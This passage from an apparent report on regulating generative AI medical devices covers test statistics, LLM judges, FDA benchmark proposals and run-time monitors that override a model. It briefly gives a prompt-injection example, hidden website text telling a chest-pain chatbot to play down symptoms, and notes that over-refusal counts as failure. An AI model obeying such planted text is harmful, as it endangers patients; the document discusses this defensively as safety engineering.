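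A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In the earlier example of 1,000 letters at temperature 1, the model nearly always got 20 letters wrong and nearly always got the other 980 right, which gives a correlation of 0.51. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured correlations between 0.5 and 0.85 for medical advice. Its benchmark has 100 cases, each in its original form and in ten variants with changes to details that should not affect the advice. By the formula, these 1,100 items are worth between 116 and 183 independent tests. Wu and colleagues allowed for this by treating each case and its variants as one unit when calculating margins of error.

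The formula is meant for estimating an average, so it is only a rough guide when no test has failed. A maker who wants to make a cautious claim from tests with no failures should count each letter once, however many times the model summarised it. In the example, 10,000 summaries of 1,000 letters with no failures would then support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent.

Different letters can be correlated too, if they come from the same patient or the same hospital template. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who suspects that tests are correlated but isn't sure. Salako and Zhao found that a run of tests without failures first raises the assessor's confidence and then, if it goes on long enough, lowers it.

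If a tool that nobody expected to be perfect passes a million tests without a failure, it may be very good, but the tests may also have been too easy, or the checker may have missed failures. The longer the perfect run lasts, the more plausible these other explanations become. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a few scattered failures give an assessor more confidence than no failures would, because they are evidence that failures don't come in clusters. The effect disappears if the assessor has grounds to think that the software may contain no faults at all, which is reasonable for a very simple reactor shutdown system but not for a language model.

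### Errors in judging the answers

Since doctors' time is so expensive, many developers have a second language model judge the answers. The judge makes mistakes of its own, and when errors are rare these can outnumber the errors it is looking for. Suppose the tool gets 1 percent of summaries wrong. The judge detects 90 percent of the wrong ones (its sensitivity) and passes 98 percent of the correct ones (its specificity). Over 10,000 summaries, the results would be:

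| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct summaries | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 2.9 percent of outputs as errors, almost three times the true error rate, and more than two-thirds of those flags are false alarms.

A maker who knows how accurate the judge is can correct the figure:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

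Here the corrected error rate is (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 1 percent. But this result depends heavily on the specificity. If the maker estimates specificity at 97.5 percent instead of 98, the corrected error rate is 0.4 percent, and at 98.5 percent it is 1.6 percent. To measure specificity to within half a percentage point, the maker would need about 3,000 summaries that experts had confirmed to be correct, so doctors would still have many summaries to read.

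The maker could instead ask doctors to review only the 288 flagged summaries. They would find the 90 real errors and discard the false alarms. The 10 errors that the judge missed would still be among the 9,712 summaries it passed. If doctors also read 300 of those summaries and found no errors, they could conclude from the zero-failure bound only that fewer than 1 percent were wrong, which allows up to 97 missed errors. The true error rate across all 10,000 summaries could then be anywhere from 0.9 percent to almost 1.9 percent.

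Planting known errors is an easier way to measure how many the judge misses, if the planted errors resemble the real ones. The worst case is a judge that consistently makes the same mistake as the tool, such as misreading an abbreviation in the same way. It would pass that error every time, so more tests would add passes without revealing the error.

The evidence on how well language models judge medical answers is mixed. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser that compared the absolute scores given by different models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the models' agreement with one another was 0.042, although each model was consistent with itself. Wu and colleagues' automated grader did much better, scoring 0.804 for agreement with physicians, slightly above the 0.784 that the physicians reached with one another.

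The difference probably comes from the task. Wu and colleagues' grader compared each answer with a list of actions that specialists had already rated for that case, so the grader had to recognise an action but not judge whether the action was dangerous. A maker can get a reliable judge this way, but must first pay specialists to write the list. Even then, the correction above needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately, so good agreement alone isn't enough.

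*No-Harm-Jury* uses a panel of judges that made 99,715 scoring decisions on 2,849 answers. It cites research in which a varied panel outperformed a single large model. Averaging the judges' scores can reduce errors that differ from judge to judge, but not an error they all make.

Testers also need to record what kind of error they found. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but some records show only that it failed. The paper finds that assessors using such records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious. A log for the letter tool that records only "error" has the same defect, because it doesn't distinguish an invented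 allergy from a missing one.

### Measured error rates of clinical models

Asgari and colleagues, who tested GPT-4, provide the best-documented error rates for clinical notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of note sentences, and the notes left out relevant information from 3.45 percent of the 49,590 transcript sentences. Hallucinations were rarer than omissions, but 44 percent of them were rated major, compared with 17 percent of omissions.

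A doctor reads and signs a whole note, so a safety case needs the rate per note more than the rate per sentence. The sentences are also far from independent, because each note contains about 29 of them and the developers repeatedly generated notes from the same consultations. The consultations come from PriMock, a set of mock appointments, so they may be tidier than real ones.

The most impressive result came from a series of four prompts that produced notes in a fixed structure. Major omissions fell from 61 with the first prompt to none with the last. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop, so the last prompt was very probably better than the first. The evidence that its error rate is low is much weaker. Finding no major omissions in 25 notes supports the claim that they occur in fewer than 11 percent of notes. Even that assumes a fresh test, but the developers had been revising the prompt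 in response to errors in earlier rounds. The same 25 notes also contained two major hallucinations.

Asgari and colleagues compare their best results favourably with notes written by people. The notes from their last prompt each had about two errors and omissions combined, while the human notes, in an earlier study, each had about one error and four omissions. Different reviewers counted the errors and omissions in the two studies under different rules, so this comparison is less reliable than the one between prompts.

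Wu and colleagues provide the most careful measurement available for medical advice, updated with models from 2026. Their cases come from real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, with three physicians judging how much harm each action could cause if taken or omitted. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

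Twenty language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37 percent of cases, so every system was better than no advice.

These percentages are not rates of harm in practice, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Three physicians searched a random sample of 4,356 consultations for cases with enough detail and clinical significance, and the final set has ten cases from each of ten specialties, regardless of each specialty's share of real questions. The grader was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Both choices make sense for comparing systems but move the benchmark away from any hospital's operational profile.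 Even if the cases had been a random sample, three severe errors in 100 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 7.6 percent.

Other studies report widely varying rates of unsafe or hallucinated output. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a physician-led evaluation that found 5 to 13 percent of chatbot replies to real patients' questions unsafe. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study on stroke, the average hallucination rate was 33.6 percent for single models and 20.6 percent for a system of several models working together. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* puts the published range for hallucinations in medical summaries at 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Such a range is weak evidence about the technology as a whole because the studies used different models, tasks and definitions.

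| Source | What the reviewers or graders counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences with a hallucination | 1.47% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentences wrongly left out | 3.45% |
| Wu and colleagues | Cases with a potentially severe error | 2.9–24.6%, depending on the system |
| Evaluation cited in *No-Harm-Jury* | Unsafe replies to patients | 5–13% |
| Study cited in the Alzheimer's review | Fabricated answers to caregivers | 0 of 60 |

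### Claims that such rates can support

Measured rates are most useful for comparisons. When two versions answer the same cases, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and a grader's bias matters less if the grader is equally strict with both. Wu and colleagues could therefore show that the clinical tools did better as a group than the four best general models, although neither group's absolute rate would apply in a clinic.

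A maker can also support a moderate absolute claim about one version of a product in one setting. Suppose doctors check 3,000 randomly chosen summaries from a hospital and find no wrong doses. The upper limit on the rate of wrong doses is then about 1 in 1,000. In the invented hazard log's trial, doctors caught 57 of 60 planted errors. They missed 5 percent, but with so few errors, the upper limit on their miss rate is about 12 percent. Multiplying the two limits gives fewer than one undetected wrong dose in 8,000 summaries, or at most about six a year in a hospital that produces 50,000 summaries annually.

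Each limit holds with 95 percent confidence, so the hospital can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold. The claim also assumes that doctors on a busy ward catch real errors as often as doctors in a trial catch planted ones, which may well be false. The hospital could still compare this figure with its present rate of prescribing errors to decide whether the tool is acceptable.

The hospital could not show by testing alone that its summaries meet aviation's limit for hazardous failures, about 10⁻⁷. If it applied that limit to each summary, its doctors would have to check 30 million summaries without finding a wrong dose. At 20 minutes each, that would take 10 million hours.

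## Assessing a device the way clinicians are assessed

Before granting a licence, licensing bodies test a sample of what doctors need to know rather than checking each doctor's work on 30 million cases. New doctors then practise under supervision. The FDA has suggested that makers could assess generative medical devices in a similar way, with a broad exam followed by a trial in realistic conditions.

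The suggestion comes from *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper the FDA released on 18 August 2026. It is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the paper does not set out what evidence the agency will expect from makers or address whether existing law allows the approaches discussed. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA issued a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance took several more years.

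According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA thinks that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. Those methods test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and generative devices may have too wide a range of both for this to be practical. A random sample of real inputs would give an error rate however wide the range, but a new chatbot has no past conversations to sample, and few conversations in a random sample would be dangerous. Whoever writes an exam can include dangerous cases deliberately.

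A hypothetical chatbot is designed for adults with chest pain. Users describe their symptoms in their own words. The chatbot asks some questions, then advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor within a day, or rest at home.

### The two-axis risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis shows what the function does, in four steps: it gives information without directing anyone, directs someone to act, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes the agency's examples, which include these:

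| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to adjust long-acting insulin |
| Autonomous action | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The chatbot only writes text, but the FDA's example places it in a high-risk part of the grid. Adding "talk to your doctor" to every reply would not necessarily move it out. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA regards directiveness as a continuum. An output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words like "should". "Pain like yours usually comes from a strained muscle" contains no instruction, but it could easily lead someone having a heart attack to stay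 at home. The FDA is also considering whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into advice.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, with the activity axis standing for the probability of harm. The comparison is partly right, because less supervision makes an error more likely to reach a patient, but the grid leaves out how often the device makes errors. It works more like aviation's assurance levels, which are set before anyone has measured performance and determine how much evidence a maker needs.

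The FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require. Covington adds that it's unclear how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device, and that the FDA doesn't explain which generative functions count as devices.

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and suppliers of general-purpose models, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. Otherwise, it argues, makers may describe similar devices differently, and a small difference in description could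 greatly change what a maker has to do.

Innolitics places Unpacked, a Limbic device in which a language model exchanges messages with patients, in the band for supervised action. It also cites clinician oversight as a reason to place the device towards the "limited" end of the harm axis, so the same safeguard lowers the device's assessed risk twice. The Chamber's proposal would make this standard practice by having the harm axis reflect any human reviewer between the output and the patient. The FDA could prevent this double counting by applying its documentation rule for ordinary device software, under which makers judge the harm before they count any safeguards.

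The Chamber also objects to treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. The FDA worries that patients often can't tell whether an output is correct. The Chamber replies that a tool that gathers points for a future appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify treating the chest-pain chatbot as less risky, because its users act on the advice before any clinician sees it.

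### Ten benchmark elements

After placing the chatbot on the grid, the maker would run standardised tests outside the clinic, a step the FDA calls benchmarking. It would test the finished device, because a good score for the underlying model is weak evidence that the product performs well. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the prompts, retrieved documents, safeguards and user interface can all change how a device performs.

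The FDA lists ten elements that such tests could cover, and a maker would choose among them according to the device's intended use and risk. The first two columns below condense Innolitics' summary of the list, and the third gives invented tests for the chatbot:

| Element | What the FDA would examine | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Escalating too little, too late or too often | The user first mentions jaw pain in the fourth message |
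| Staying within scope | Manipulation, drift and excessive refusal | The user asks it to choose a blood pressure drug |
| Handling uncertainty | False confidence, and failure to defer to a clinician | The user's answers contradict each other |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions and special populations | A user with diabetes has a heart attack with little pain |
| Gathering information | Follow-up questions and settling on an answer too soon | The user insists that it's only heartburn |
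| Working with numbers | Doses, units and implausible values | The user reports a pulse of 800 |
| Communication | Clarity, empathy, pressure and over-reliance | The user doesn't understand "radiating pain" |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording and long conversations | Ten users describe the same symptoms differently |
| Performance across groups | Demographics, dialects and literacy | The user writes in a regional dialect |
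| Agentic conduct | Planning, tool errors and human checkpoints | None, unless the chatbot can call the ambulance itself |

The FDA counts needless escalation and excessive refusal as failures, so a device can't pass simply by being cautious. Suppose 1,000 people use the chatbot and 40 of them have an emergency. If the chatbot told everyone to call an ambulance, it would miss nobody but send out 960 unnecessary ambulances. A more selective version might recognise 38 of the 40 emergencies and send out 192 unnecessary ambulances. Someone has to decide whether avoiding 768 unnecessary trips justifies missing two emergencies. The maker therefore needs one limit for missed emergencies and another for false alarms, and has to set both before testing.

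Under the approach the FDA describes, device makers would also fix their methods and scoring rules in advance. Graders, including any language model acting as judge, would be independent of both the device maker and the developer of the underlying model. Innolitics, a consultancy, reads this as permission to use language models as judges if they are independent and qualified. It has long campaigned for such judges because experts could then check a sample of answers instead of every one. But independence would not remove the false alarms and shared blind spots that make a judge's error counts hard to interpret.

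The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions in training, the best scores may be too close together to distinguish devices, and the cases may not resemble real patients. At an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024, Badano, whose team works on evaluation at the agency's device centre, warned that benchmarking can reward models for fitting one dataset. Badano described expert review as more adaptable and clinically relevant, but costly and subjective.

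One remedy under discussion is for independent organisations to keep test sets secret. They could give every maker the same exam, so that FDA reviewers could compare devices directly. There would be more to gain from cheating on a shared exam than on a test for a single product, so the organisations would have to replace the questions regularly. They would also need several exams, because the chatbot and the letter-summarising tool have little in common.

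### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Real users may behave in ways that no benchmark anticipated. The FDA therefore suggests a second stage, clinical confirmation, with five possible methods. Innolitics lists them in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. For the chatbot, they might look like this:

1. Retrospective evaluation: the maker runs the chatbot on old messages to a nurse advice line and compares its advice with the patients' eventual diagnoses.
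2. Shadow deployment: the chatbot receives new messages as they arrive and records its advice, but only the nurses reply.
3. Standardised patients: trained actors describe scripted symptoms and answer the chatbot's questions.
4. Clinician adjudication: doctors judge the advice in real cases, perhaps without knowing whether a nurse or the chatbot wrote it.
5. Prospective study: the maker recruits new patients, perhaps assigns them at random to the chatbot or the advice line, and follows what happens to them.

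The first two methods work better for the letter tool than for the chatbot. A letter is the same whichever tool summarises it, so a hospital can run the tool on yesterday's letters and see what it would have written. But a conversation depends on what both sides say, so if the nurse never asked whether the pain spread to the arm, the record won't contain the answer, even if the chatbot would have asked. The maker can still test the chatbot's advice on the information the nurse collected, but not how well the chatbot collects information itself.

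Actors can answer any question, which solves this problem. However, they know their scripts and aren't in pain, so they may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened user would. Only studies of real users can show whether people follow the chatbot's advice. If a user ignores a correct instruction to call an ambulance, the device has failed to protect them, even though its answer would be correct on a benchmark.

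The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. The chatbot's high position on the grid suggests that it might need one, but the agency hasn't stated where the requirement would begin. In its comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough. The letter tool's maker could make a good case for shadow deployment, but using it to test the chatbot would leave out the conversation.

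Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, considers all five methods reasonable and notes that makers have used them for other devices. Lenz expects the statistics to be the difficult part. The FDA has asked for advice on which outcomes to measure and how many patients to include. Missed heart attacks should be rare, so a small study could easily find none.

Lenz also observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device engineers already call verification and validation. Verification checks that a product meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. If so, the FDA has proposed familiar stages under new names, which could make them harder for makers to fit into their existing quality systems.

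### What counts as a pass

The FDA suggests comparing the performance of many generative devices with that of clinicians. It offers as the standard either a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects accepted care or "a median clinician in practice", in a passage reproduced in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

These standards can give opposite results. Suppose a panel reviews 100 chest-pain cases and agrees that 40 need an ambulance. The median family doctor, working alone, recognises 36 of them, and the chatbot recognises 37. The chatbot does slightly better than the median family doctor but misses three emergencies. If the median heart specialist recognises 39, the chatbot does worse than the median specialist. The FDA acknowledges that makers would have to choose whether to compare a device with generalists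 or specialists.

The comparison also depends on who uses the device. A doctor checks the letter tool's summaries, so it makes sense to measure the two together, but nobody checks the chatbot's advice, so its maker has to measure the chatbot alone. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA also asks whether makers should sometimes compare a device with the care people would get without it, which might be a long wait or nothing. This could be a very low standard. Every system that Wu and colleagues tested on medical advice would have passed it, even though the worst made potentially severe errors in almost a quarter of cases.

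Lenz raises a more basic objection. A maker should derive its acceptance criteria from its written design inputs. The FDA discusses the standards a device might have to meet, but doesn't explain how to write design inputs for a product whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. Lenz suggests that this question should come before any discussion of risk and testing methods.

Comparing the chatbot with clinicians partly answers the objection. Its maker can't list every description of chest pain that should lead to an ambulance, but it can ask a panel to judge each test case and require the chatbot to agree with the panel as often as the median doctor does. This gives the maker a numerical criterion without a complete specification. The criterion covers only the test cases, so the maker also needs a reason to think that they represent the rest.

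Clinicians provide no useful standard for errors they don't make. For example, a user might paste in website text containing a hidden instruction to play down symptoms, and the chatbot might obey it. Doctors have no comparable error rate, so the maker would have to set an acceptable rate by working out how much harm the failure could do, as it would for an ordinary hazard. A comparison with clinicians therefore can't replace the rest of the maker's safety analysis.

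### How far the comparison with licensing holds

The FDA says its approach is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). It cites similar earlier proposals, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

The analogy does show that incomplete testing can't by itself be a reason to reject a device, since society accepts medical exams that cover a tiny fraction of the cases a doctor will meet. A device can also take a much longer exam than a doctor can. If 1,000 doctors each answer 300 questions, examiners learn a little about each of them. One model could answer all 300,000 questions, and the results would apply to every identical copy. Marking free-text answers would be expensive, but the maker would need to do it only once for each version.

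The exam works for doctors partly because human abilities tend to be correlated. A candidate who recognises a heart attack from one patient's description will usually recognise it when another patient describes it differently, so examiners can learn a lot from a few cases. But rewording a question can change a language model's answer, as *PSF-Med* found for questions about medical images, so examiners can infer less about similar questions from a model's correct answer than from a doctor's.

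The FDA's list partly allows for this, since it includes rewording and deliberate manipulation. But nobody can test for a weakness until someone has thought of it. Makers could also check how well the benchmark predicts performance by putting several versions of a device through it and then through clinical confirmation, to see whether the highest-scoring versions also gave patients the best advice. If they didn't, a high benchmark score would deserve little weight.

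The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would prefer to drop the idea of general "competency". It wants makers to show that a device performs specific tasks safely under its intended conditions, and to state where it is unreliable. Its examples include gathering information, identifying treatments and recognising when to escalate. These tasks overlap heavily with the FDA's elements, which makers would also select to suit the intended use, so the two proposals could lead to very similar tests.

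They differ more in what a pass would mean. If the chatbot did well on chest pain, "competent" might suggest that it could also handle headaches, while the Chamber's wording would not. That wording helps regulators, and also makers, who would have a narrower claim to defend. But people can describe chest pain in countless ways, so the maker would still have to argue from the descriptions it tested to the ones it didn't.

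A licence also makes a particular person answerable for mistakes. A device can't take responsibility, so someone else must. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups told the FDA developers should be responsible, because they are best placed to evaluate their products. This is hard to dispute for the chest-pain chatbot, since no doctor takes part in the conversation. The AMA, a national association of US doctors, has called more generally for oversight that matches the risk and protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

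The analogy also creates a legal difficulty. U.S. states license doctors, while the FDA regulates devices. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The FDA has not resolved this question, and renaming the assessment wouldn't resolve it.

A chatbot's errors are also distributed differently from doctors' errors. Suppose 2 percent of doctors don't know that a heart attack can feel like indigestion, and the licensing exam fails to detect this. Among 1,000 clinics with one doctor each, about 20 would have a doctor with this gap. Now suppose all 1,000 clinics use the same chatbot, and there is a 2 percent chance that it has the gap and passed the exam anyway. The expected number of affected clinics is still 20, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

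An exam that lets through a few weak doctors may therefore be too lenient for a single widely used device. The FDA could demand a higher pass mark for devices with more users, but neither axis of its grid measures how many people rely on the same model. A second opinion would also protect patients less, because another clinic with the same chatbot would probably repeat the mistake.

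## Placing the model inside a system with fixed limits

Containment limits the damage from a fault in a widely used model by placing the model inside a system that never lets it decide anything dangerous on its own. A conventional program in that system might check the model's output, restrict it to a safe range, or take over when something goes wrong. In the letter-summarising tool, for example, a program could compare every dose in the summary with the original letter and blank out any that the letter doesn't contain.

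The maker's strongest safety claim is then about the program. "The summary never shows a dose that isn't in the letter" is true if the program works, no matter how often the model gets doses wrong. Engineers can also write requirements for the program, trace its code and test it by the usual methods. But the claim is narrower than "the summary is correct", because a summary could still put a dose from the letter beside the wrong drug.

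### Run-time assurance in aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor flying nearby radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

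*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this incident to introduce run-time assurance, in which a trusted system monitors an unverified controller and overrides it when necessary. The unverified controller in the F-16 was the pilot, but it could also be a neural network, because the override works the same way for any controller.

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998 and Sha summed up in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". The standards body ASTM turned it into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The standard calls the unverified part the complex function and surrounds it with four trusted components:

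1. The input manager checks incoming data for consistency and passes on only what it has validated.
2. The safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both for signs of misbehaviour.
3. The switch normally passes on the complex function's commands, but changes to another source when the monitor tells it to.
4. The recovery function supplies those other commands, which keep the aircraft in a safe state.

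The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches a limit. Suppose a neural network steers a cargo drone that must not cross a boundary around a town. If the drone can slow down by *a* metres per second every second, the highest speed from which it can stop within *d* metres is

v = √(2ad)

With *a* equal to 5, this gives:

| Distance to the boundary | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 10 m/s |
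| 40 m | 20 m/s |
| 90 m | 30 m/s |

A drone flying towards the boundary at 20 metres per second from 10 metres away hasn't broken any rule yet, but nothing can now prevent it from doing so. If the monitor and switch take half a second to react, the drone travels another 10 metres, so the monitor has to act 50 metres from the boundary instead of 40. The monitor needs only the drone's position and speed, not the reason the network steered towards the town. A German Aerospace Center air cargo delivery project uses a similar boundary and ends the flight if the aircraft crosses it.

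Under F3269, the trusted components must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If bad steering could cause a catastrophe, they must all be level A, even though a catastrophe would require both the network and its safeguards to fail. Nobody has established how often the network misbehaves, so the maker can't assume it will behave well. Level A is still far easier to achieve for a short braking calculation than for a neural network. Nagarajan and colleagues mention work by Hook and colleagues that would give partial credit for any assurance the complex function already has.

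The maker must show that the safeguards cover every condition in which the complex function will operate. For each condition, the system needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it. For instance, if the drone would lose its position signal between tall buildings, the maker has to add another way of measuring position or prohibit flights there.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists easier upgrades among the benefits, since a maker can replace the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to verify the safeguards again when the main controller changes, but warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in that controller. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight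 Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, includes a 2017 warning that the complex function may be faulty if the recovery function has to step in repeatedly during one flight.

Researchers have begun to apply the same design to language models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as separating "capability" from "authority". The model can propose anything, but its proposals take effect only while the safety conditions hold. In *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work, a rules engine stands between AI agents and validated conventional software.

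### UpDoc's fixed dosing algorithm

UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the best-known medical example. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 through the 510(k) procedure, as substantially equivalent to an existing insulin calculator, d-Nav. A doctor first sets a starting dose, a maximum dose, a target range for blood glucose and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by typing, chatting or speaking, and the app replies with the next dose.

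The company's summary, published with the clearance letter in FDA (2025), divides the cloud software into a Conversation Service and a Clinical Service. It also describes several limits on what the app can tell a patient to do:

| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Any change of dose | At most 20 percent up or down, unless the doctor specifies otherwise |
| Successive increases | 3 to 10 days apart, depending on the insulin |
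| Repeated decreases | The doctor has to review them |
| A symptom the plan doesn't cover | The app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention |

In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced that this was the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models". On the same day, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautioned that the announcement might concern a newer version. *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, has since linked the announcement to the December clearance, as does *The Weekly Inference*, by the law firm Steptoe.

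According to Steptoe, a locked algorithm calculates the dose in UpDoc and the language model handles the conversation. This makes the safety argument simpler than for the drone, because the language model never controls the dose and nothing has to take control away from it. The drone's network steers until the monitor intervenes, so the monitor has to detect trouble in time.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model, and its entries for non-clinical performance and clinical studies both read "Not applicable". But it also describes software tests and studies in which patients and clinicians used the app, and the company's summary adds cybersecurity tests. The company did no clinical testing for the submission. Neither document gives a figure for how often the Conversation Service records something different from what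 the patient said.

UpDoc's founders had earlier run a clinical trial of voice software for adjusting insulin. Stanford Medicine Magazine's *Alexa, manage my diabetes* reports that the trial had 32 patients, half of whom received a smart speaker with the software. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that the speaker group's glucose control and time to the best dose improved significantly compared with standard care. But the trial ended three months before the company existed, so it is evidence more for the general approach than for the cleared app. It was also too small to reveal rare harms. Even if none of the 16 patients with a speaker came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 17 percent.

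The FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists changes that UpDoc may make without a new submission. The company's summary describes five categories of change, including new insulin products, new ways to enter data and improvements to the interface. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and pass all its tests. Data from a new source must match manually entered values with "zero tolerance for deviation".

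This rule is clear for a glucose meter that sends its readings electronically, because a program can compare the two numbers. For speech, the rule can only describe the result of a test. If the app recorded 3,000 spoken values without an error, the company could claim, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate below about 1 in 1,000 for speakers like those in the test.

The plan also treats adding a language, such as Spanish or Mandarin, as an interface improvement. This is reasonable for printed instructions, but in a voice service a new language changes the part of the system most likely to make mistakes. In Spanish, 60 and 70 are "sesenta" and "setenta", which differ by one consonant. The dosing logic would be the same in every language, but it might receive wrong numbers more often in some.

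### Whether the FDA has authorised generative AI

In September 2026, three months after UpDoc's announcement, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA, which is part of the department, had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. This seems to contradict UpDoc. Neither side addresses the other's statement in these accounts, so any explanation of the discrepancy is an inference.

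The most likely explanation is that the department classifies a device by the function the FDA reviewed. The FDA reviewed UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator, and a fixed algorithm produces the dose. On this view, a language model that only collects the calculator's inputs doesn't make UpDoc a generative AI device, and both statements can be true.

Alternatively, the version cleared in December may have had no language model. This is less likely, because Innolitics cites reports from early 2024 that UpDoc's technology already used several, including GPT-4. But the FDA's public record doesn't identify any model, so we can't tell from it whether the cleared version had one.

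If the first explanation is right, UpDoc is a useful precedent for containment but a poor one for language models that give medical advice themselves. Innolitics thinks UpDoc could probably use the 510(k) procedure instead of De Novo, the route for new types of device, because of its narrow design. It advises other makers to put fixed clinical logic behind a boundary that only structured data can cross. A maker who follows this advice may get a product approved without showing how reliable its language model is in general. That is defensible if the maker shows how reliably the model fills in the data.

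### A misheard glucose value

Innolitics identifies the boundary between the model and the fixed algorithm as the main remaining hazard. A fixed algorithm prevents the model from inventing an insulin dose, but the model can still pass on the wrong facts.

Suppose a doctor's plan raises the dose by 10 percent whenever the average of three morning readings is above 130. A patient on 20 units has readings of 115, 116 and 114, so the dose should stay the same. The patient says "one fifteen", "one sixteen" and "one fourteen", but the service records 150, 160 and 140. The recorded average is 150 instead of 115, so the algorithm follows the plan correctly and raises the dose to 22 units. Zheng and colleagues describe the general problem that later reasoning can be formally correct about a wrong picture of the world.

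The fixed limits help in this case. If the service had misheard only the first reading, the average would have been about 127 and the dose would not have changed. The 20 percent cap keeps each increase small, and the doctor's maximum keeps the dose from rising indefinitely. The mistake might correct itself, because extra insulin could bring the readings below 100, and "ninety-five" is harder to mishear.

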